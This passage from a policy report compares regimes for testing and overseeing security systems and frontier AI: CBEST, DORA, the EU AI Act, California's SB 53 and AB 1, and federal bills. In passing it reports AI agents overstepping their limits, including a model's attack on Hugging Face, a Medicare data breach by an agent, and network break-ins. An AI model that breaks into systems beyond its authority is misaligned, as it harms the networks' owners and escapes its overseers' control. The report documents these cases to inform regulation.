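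Certification may also have slowed the repair, which would support those who think there are too many rules. Infineon had a working fix by late July 2024, but as of early September NinjaLab knew of no version that had passed an evaluation. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products had to go through certification again with updated software.

The certificates may still have some value. *sec-certs* (2023), a large automated study, found that some of the scheme's security requirements are associated with fewer and less severe flaws. The requirements may not be the cause, since careful manufacturers may be more likely to choose them.

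Outsiders with no official role found both Infineon flaws, which supports one part of the case for testing. Nemec and colleagues found theirs by looking for patterns in a large number of keys, without taking a chip apart or seeing its software. The evaluators could have done the same. Their failure to find the flaw is a reason to open certified products to more outside testing, which would not require a new regulator.

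The response depended on who had the power to act. The manufacturer and the official warning systems failed to alert Estonia, which learned of the problem from the researchers. The state then suspended the digital certificates on 760,000 cards and offered a software update. A month later, holders had updated about 330,000 cards, many of them from their own computers, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). Estonia could act because it had issued the cards and could suspend their certificates. People with the same chip in a laptop or an office pass had to rely on whoever had sold it to them.

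## How can law make test results count?

Estonia could act on the Infineon flaw because it controlled its identity cards. A law can give similar control over a security system to someone who neither makes nor uses it. Governments have done this in quite different ways, and financial regulators have the most experience.

### Staged attacks on banks

Britain's financial regulators have tested important banks with a scheme called CBEST since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide for participants, divides a test into four phases. For a bank's payment service, they might go like this:

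1. *Initiation.* The bank and its regulators agree that payments are what the attackers should go after. A few managers run the exercise and keep it secret from the staff who defend the network.
2. *Threat intelligence.* A specialist firm works out who would want to attack this bank and how. It might describe a gang that tricks an employee into revealing a password and then works its way towards the payment system.
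3. *Penetration testing.* Certified testers carry out that attack on the bank's live systems, and the managers watch how soon the defenders notice.
4. *Closure.* The bank draws up a repair plan, and its supervisors follow the plan's progress.

Regulators choose which firms undergo CBEST tests, and a bank can hardly refuse its supervisors. CBEST has no pass mark, but a bad result matters because of the last phase, when supervisors who think the repairs are too slow can use their general powers over the bank, including restricting its business. Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia and Saudi Arabia have similar schemes, according to *What is cyber threat intelligence and how is it used?* (2024), a guide from CREST, which accredits testing companies.

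The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests a legal duty. Supervisors pick the banks, insurers and exchanges whose failure would do the most damage, and each must normally be tested at least every three years. The live attack must last at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck at the outer defences, the managers running the exercise can let them in so that they can test the inner defences too.

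After the test, the testers and defenders review the attack together and replay parts of it. The bank sends its supervisor a summary and a repair plan. The supervisor then issues a document confirming that the test followed the rules, so that other countries' supervisors need not repeat it. The document does not certify that the bank is secure, because no attack test can show that.

DORA also covers real attacks. A bank has to notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

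The three-year interval between staged attacks would be a weakness for AI. A bank that replaced the model in its network agent every three months would run about 12 versions in that time. DORA partly makes up for this by requiring ordinary tests of critical systems at least once a year, but even those would miss most versions.

### What the bank tests have found

At first, only participating firms saw the results of CBEST tests. The regulators released general findings more widely in 2023 (Linklaters, 2023) and now do so every year. The latest edition, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, came out in January 2026. Testers were still finding gaps in basic defences, particularly in installing security patches and controlling who can log in to what, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

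A sceptic could say that more than a decade of tests should have eliminated such simple faults. The published findings are not enough to judge whether the tests work. They do not name the firms, so outsiders cannot see whether a bank that did badly in one test did better in the next, and there is no comparison group of similar banks that were never tested. The faults may persist partly because banks repair the particular hole that the testers used but not its cause. In *Bank of England on cyber defences*, Rowe reports that the regulators warn that tactical fixes are not enough.

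There is good evidence that these tests keep finding real weaknesses, and that people who can insist on repairs learn about them. Public evidence that banks are safer as a result is harder to find.

### Which security systems the EU AI Act covers

DORA and CBEST test organisations. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to what people use them for.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned police from matching faces live in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a kidnapped person, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

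Below the ban is a list of "high-risk" uses, which are legal if the maker and user meet certain duties. It includes:

- identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, whether live or from recordings;
- police tools that assess someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim, judge the reliability of evidence, or work as lie detectors;
- border tools that assess the risk a traveller poses, help officials decide visa and asylum applications, or identify people, other than by checking travel documents.

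A face matcher like the one in Croydon would fall under both the ban and the list. A weapons scanner like Evolv's is not on the list, because it detects objects rather than identifying people. An AI agent that defends a civilian network is usually not on it either, because the Act does not treat tools used only for cybersecurity as safety components of infrastructure. The Act's strictest duties therefore do not apply to two of the roles in which testing matters most.

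### What makers must show, and to whom

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee and overrule it. The system must log its operation and resist attempts to manipulate it. The instructions must state how accurate the system is.

The maker also has to choose its measures and thresholds before it tests, which gives it less chance to advertise whichever figure looks best. The Cognitec face matcher, for example, could look almost perfect or badly biased, depending on the measure and the threshold.

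In effect, the Act requires every maker to set a limit but gives no number of its own. It lets the maker decide first whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with the help of technical standards from European standards bodies.

As an extra safeguard for face matching, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless national or EU law exempts police or border guards because the rule would be disproportionate. The safeguard might not have helped Alvi Choudhury, because British procedure already called for two people to check his match.

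Who examines the maker's evidence depends on what the system is used for. For police lie detectors, crime-risk scores and the other police and border tools on the list, the maker assesses itself. Makers of face matchers and other biometric systems can also assess themselves if they follow the official standards in full. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor, which is a public regulator when the customer is a police or immigration authority. This arrangement depends heavily on the standards, because a vague one would let the maker approve almost anything, while a good one would make self-assessment fairly hard to abuse.

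Regulators have more power after a system goes on sale. They can demand the records, order changes and force the maker to withdraw the system. A maker that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Makers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

In an emergency, the Act also lets police start using a high-risk system before its assessment is complete, but they must request permission during or immediately after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. The Pentagon's board for waiving test rules faces no comparable check from outside the department.

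### The delay to 2027 and the military exemption

Almost none of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the start for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, the new date is 2 August 2028.

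There was a reasonable argument for waiting, because the standards were late and makers could not follow unfinished rules. This is the "measure first" position in practice. But during the 16-month delay, which is longer than the life of many AI models, a police force can buy a crime-risk tool whose maker has none of these duties.

The other gap, which is permanent, is that the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If police adopt a drone tracker that an army has been using, the tracker comes under the Act and may then need documented tests that the Act did not require for the army's use.

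### State laws that require disclosure

In the United States, the binding rules for frontier models come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit *catastrophic risk*, meaning the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved.

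Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The largest developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

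SB 53 can also make voluntary promises binding. A large developer that breaks its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials a basis for checking it. The report adds that California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

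Illinois and New York have similar frameworks. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. The state's legislature originally voted to forbid developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign dropped that prohibition and followed California's law more closely.

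California's SB 53 does not set a limit on risk, require an independent test or let the state stop a release. It does impose a reporting duty, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report its model's attack on Hugging Face, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The law generally counts a loss of control over a model as an incident when it causes death or injury, which a break-in to a computer network usually does not.

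SB 53 also has little bearing on finished security systems. The harm from a missed knife or a wrongful arrest is far below the law's threshold of 50 casualties, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activities of the federal government.

### Bills that would let Washington block a model

President Trump's executive order on frontier models rules out a licence or compulsory approval, but Congress could create one. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would let the government block certain models and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not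 published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

By early December other members of Congress had put forward three more detailed bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

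- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

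Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest proposal, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. Freely downloadable models are four to five months behind closed ones on narrow hacking tasks. If that lag held for models in general, then by the time the standards took effect, anyone could download a model as capable as the ones companies had released a year after the law passed. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost from the start, which would cover part of the delay.

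None of the three bills was close to passing. When a new Congress convenes in January 2027, bills that have not passed will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

### Amodei's plan

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit the models to outside tests and accept evaluators inside the company. A developer with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The government could block risky training, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

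Legal power over training covers problems that a test just before release would come too late to catch, such as the Medicare breach. The waiting period would also guarantee testers time, which the executive order does not. Whether 60 to 90 days is enough depends on the test. The live attack test on a European bank takes at least 84 days, not counting months of preparation.

This is still one executive's proposal, and Anthropic is among the companies it would regulate. But lawmakers have taken up similar ideas. On 7 December, the California senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would also require developers to wait before using new models for AI research and would limit the share of computing power they can devote to it (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*).

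### California's AB 1

Bauer-Kahan introduced her own bill, AB 1, on the same day, which would strengthen SB 53. Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. They would have 24 hours to report a critical incident to the government, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of a critical incident would be wide enough to include the break-ins of summer 2026.

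In the Medicare case, with the shorter 24-hour deadline, officials in California would have known by 13 August, four weeks before OpenAI told Australia. They would still have had to tell the Australian government, and no deadline helps during the weeks before a company notices what its agent has done.

The largest developers would also have to admit evaluators assigned by the state. This addresses a weakness in the Common Criteria, under which the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory. An evaluator assigned by the state does not need to please the developer to get the next job.

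As Bauer-Kahan describes AB 1, the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a developer disclose information about one. The bill would not create a licence, so a poor test result would not automatically keep a model off the market.

The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to Mowshowitz. It would therefore apply to some startups, as David Sacks fears. But the strictest duties, including the embedded evaluators, would apply only to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. A startup that spends less but has a covered model would mainly have to assess the model and report incidents.

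Mowshowitz endorses AB 1 and expects it to pass in similar form once some technical problems are fixed. California's attorney general is a co-sponsor. Committees cannot hear the bill before January.

### Inspecting secret systems

None of these American bills would give an outsider the power to inspect Maven or the Army's network agents. Several governments already let independent people examine secret work. Secrecy is the usual objection to outside inspections, and it is a good reason to choose inspectors carefully.

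Under the EU AI Act, when a police or immigration authority develops its own high-risk system, the technical records stay on its premises, and only inspectors with security clearance can read them. Police also register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister who wants to intercept someone's communications normally needs a senior judge's approval. The judges see secret material, can refuse, and answer to a commissioner who publishes an annual report and has a panel of technical advisers. A similar commissioner could review the test results of a military AI system before troops receive it and order exercises with outdated records planted among the targets.

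American nuclear weapons plants have had outside inspectors since Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. Its staff have security clearances. The board cannot order a plant to close, but the energy secretary must formally accept or reject its recommendations. In 2018 the Energy Department restricted the board's access to its sites by order, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal right of access. An agency can shut out inspectors who depend on its goodwill just when they start to find problems.

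Governments can instead put the regulator inside the department, as Britain did with military aviation after the Nimrod crash. Insiders understand the work and already have clearances. But a secretary who finds an internal watchdog inconvenient may be able to shrink it, as the cuts to the Pentagon's test office show. A law could protect the watchdog's staffing and budget. It could also require the watchdog to publish how many systems it had reviewed, refused or excused from tests, which would help an enemy very little.

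Attack tests are possible in government too. Britain has a version of CBEST for its own departments, called GBEST.

### Too few testers

All these designs need people who can test AI well and do not work for its maker. Few such people exist. Demand for them is rising quickly because a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

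In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. Johnson also notes that evaluators face conflicts of interest when they audit systems for the companies that build them.

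When independent testers are scarce, a law can accept less independent ones. DORA lets most financial firms use their own staff for two tests out of three if the supervisor approves, but the largest banks must always hire outsiders. The EU AI Act reduces the need for outside assessors much further by letting most makers assess their own systems. Self-assessment is defensible where mistakes are easy to notice and correct. It is harder to defend for a border lie detector, because a person it wrongly flags may never learn why officials turned him away.

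Sharing tests works better when many buyers use the same product. Suppose 800 schools each want to show that their scanners miss fewer than one knife in 100. If every school runs its own trial of 299 walk-throughs, they need 239,200 in total. One laboratory could instead run 2,995 for all of them and support a stricter claim, that the scanners miss fewer than one knife in 1,000. Each school could then run 29 walk-throughs to check that its own scanner was not badly installed. The total would be 26,195 walk-throughs, about a ninth as many.

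The central test would need an accompanying rule, because the schools have to trust the laboratory and the manufacturer has to supply the same version to everyone. Airports already have such an arrangement, in which governments certify scanners. DORA allows something similar when several banks depend on one technology supplier.

The table lists the main designs as of early December 2026. None includes a public numerical limit on how often a security system may fail.

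| Design | Who sets the limit | Who tests | Who can refuse or withdraw | After an incident | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | No fixed limit; regulators judge | Certified outside testers | Financial regulators, through their general powers | Firm tells its regulators | In use since 2014 |
| DORA | No fixed limit; supervisors judge | Outside testers, or approved staff at most firms | Financial supervisors | First report within 24 hours | In force since January 2025 |
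| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Maker, guided by standards | Mostly the maker | National regulators | Report within 15 days, or ten after a death | Duties start in December 2027 |
| SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | In force since January 2026 |
| Senate draft | Unsettled | Disputed | Federal government, with appeal to a court | No text published | Talks stalled in September |
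| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Developer liable for harm to others | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's plan | Government, for risky training | Developer, outside testers and embedded evaluators | Government | Government could block further training | Proposal |
| AB 1 | Developer, with state oversight | Developer, alongside state-assigned evaluators | State, by emergency order | Report within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at risk | Introduced on 7 December |
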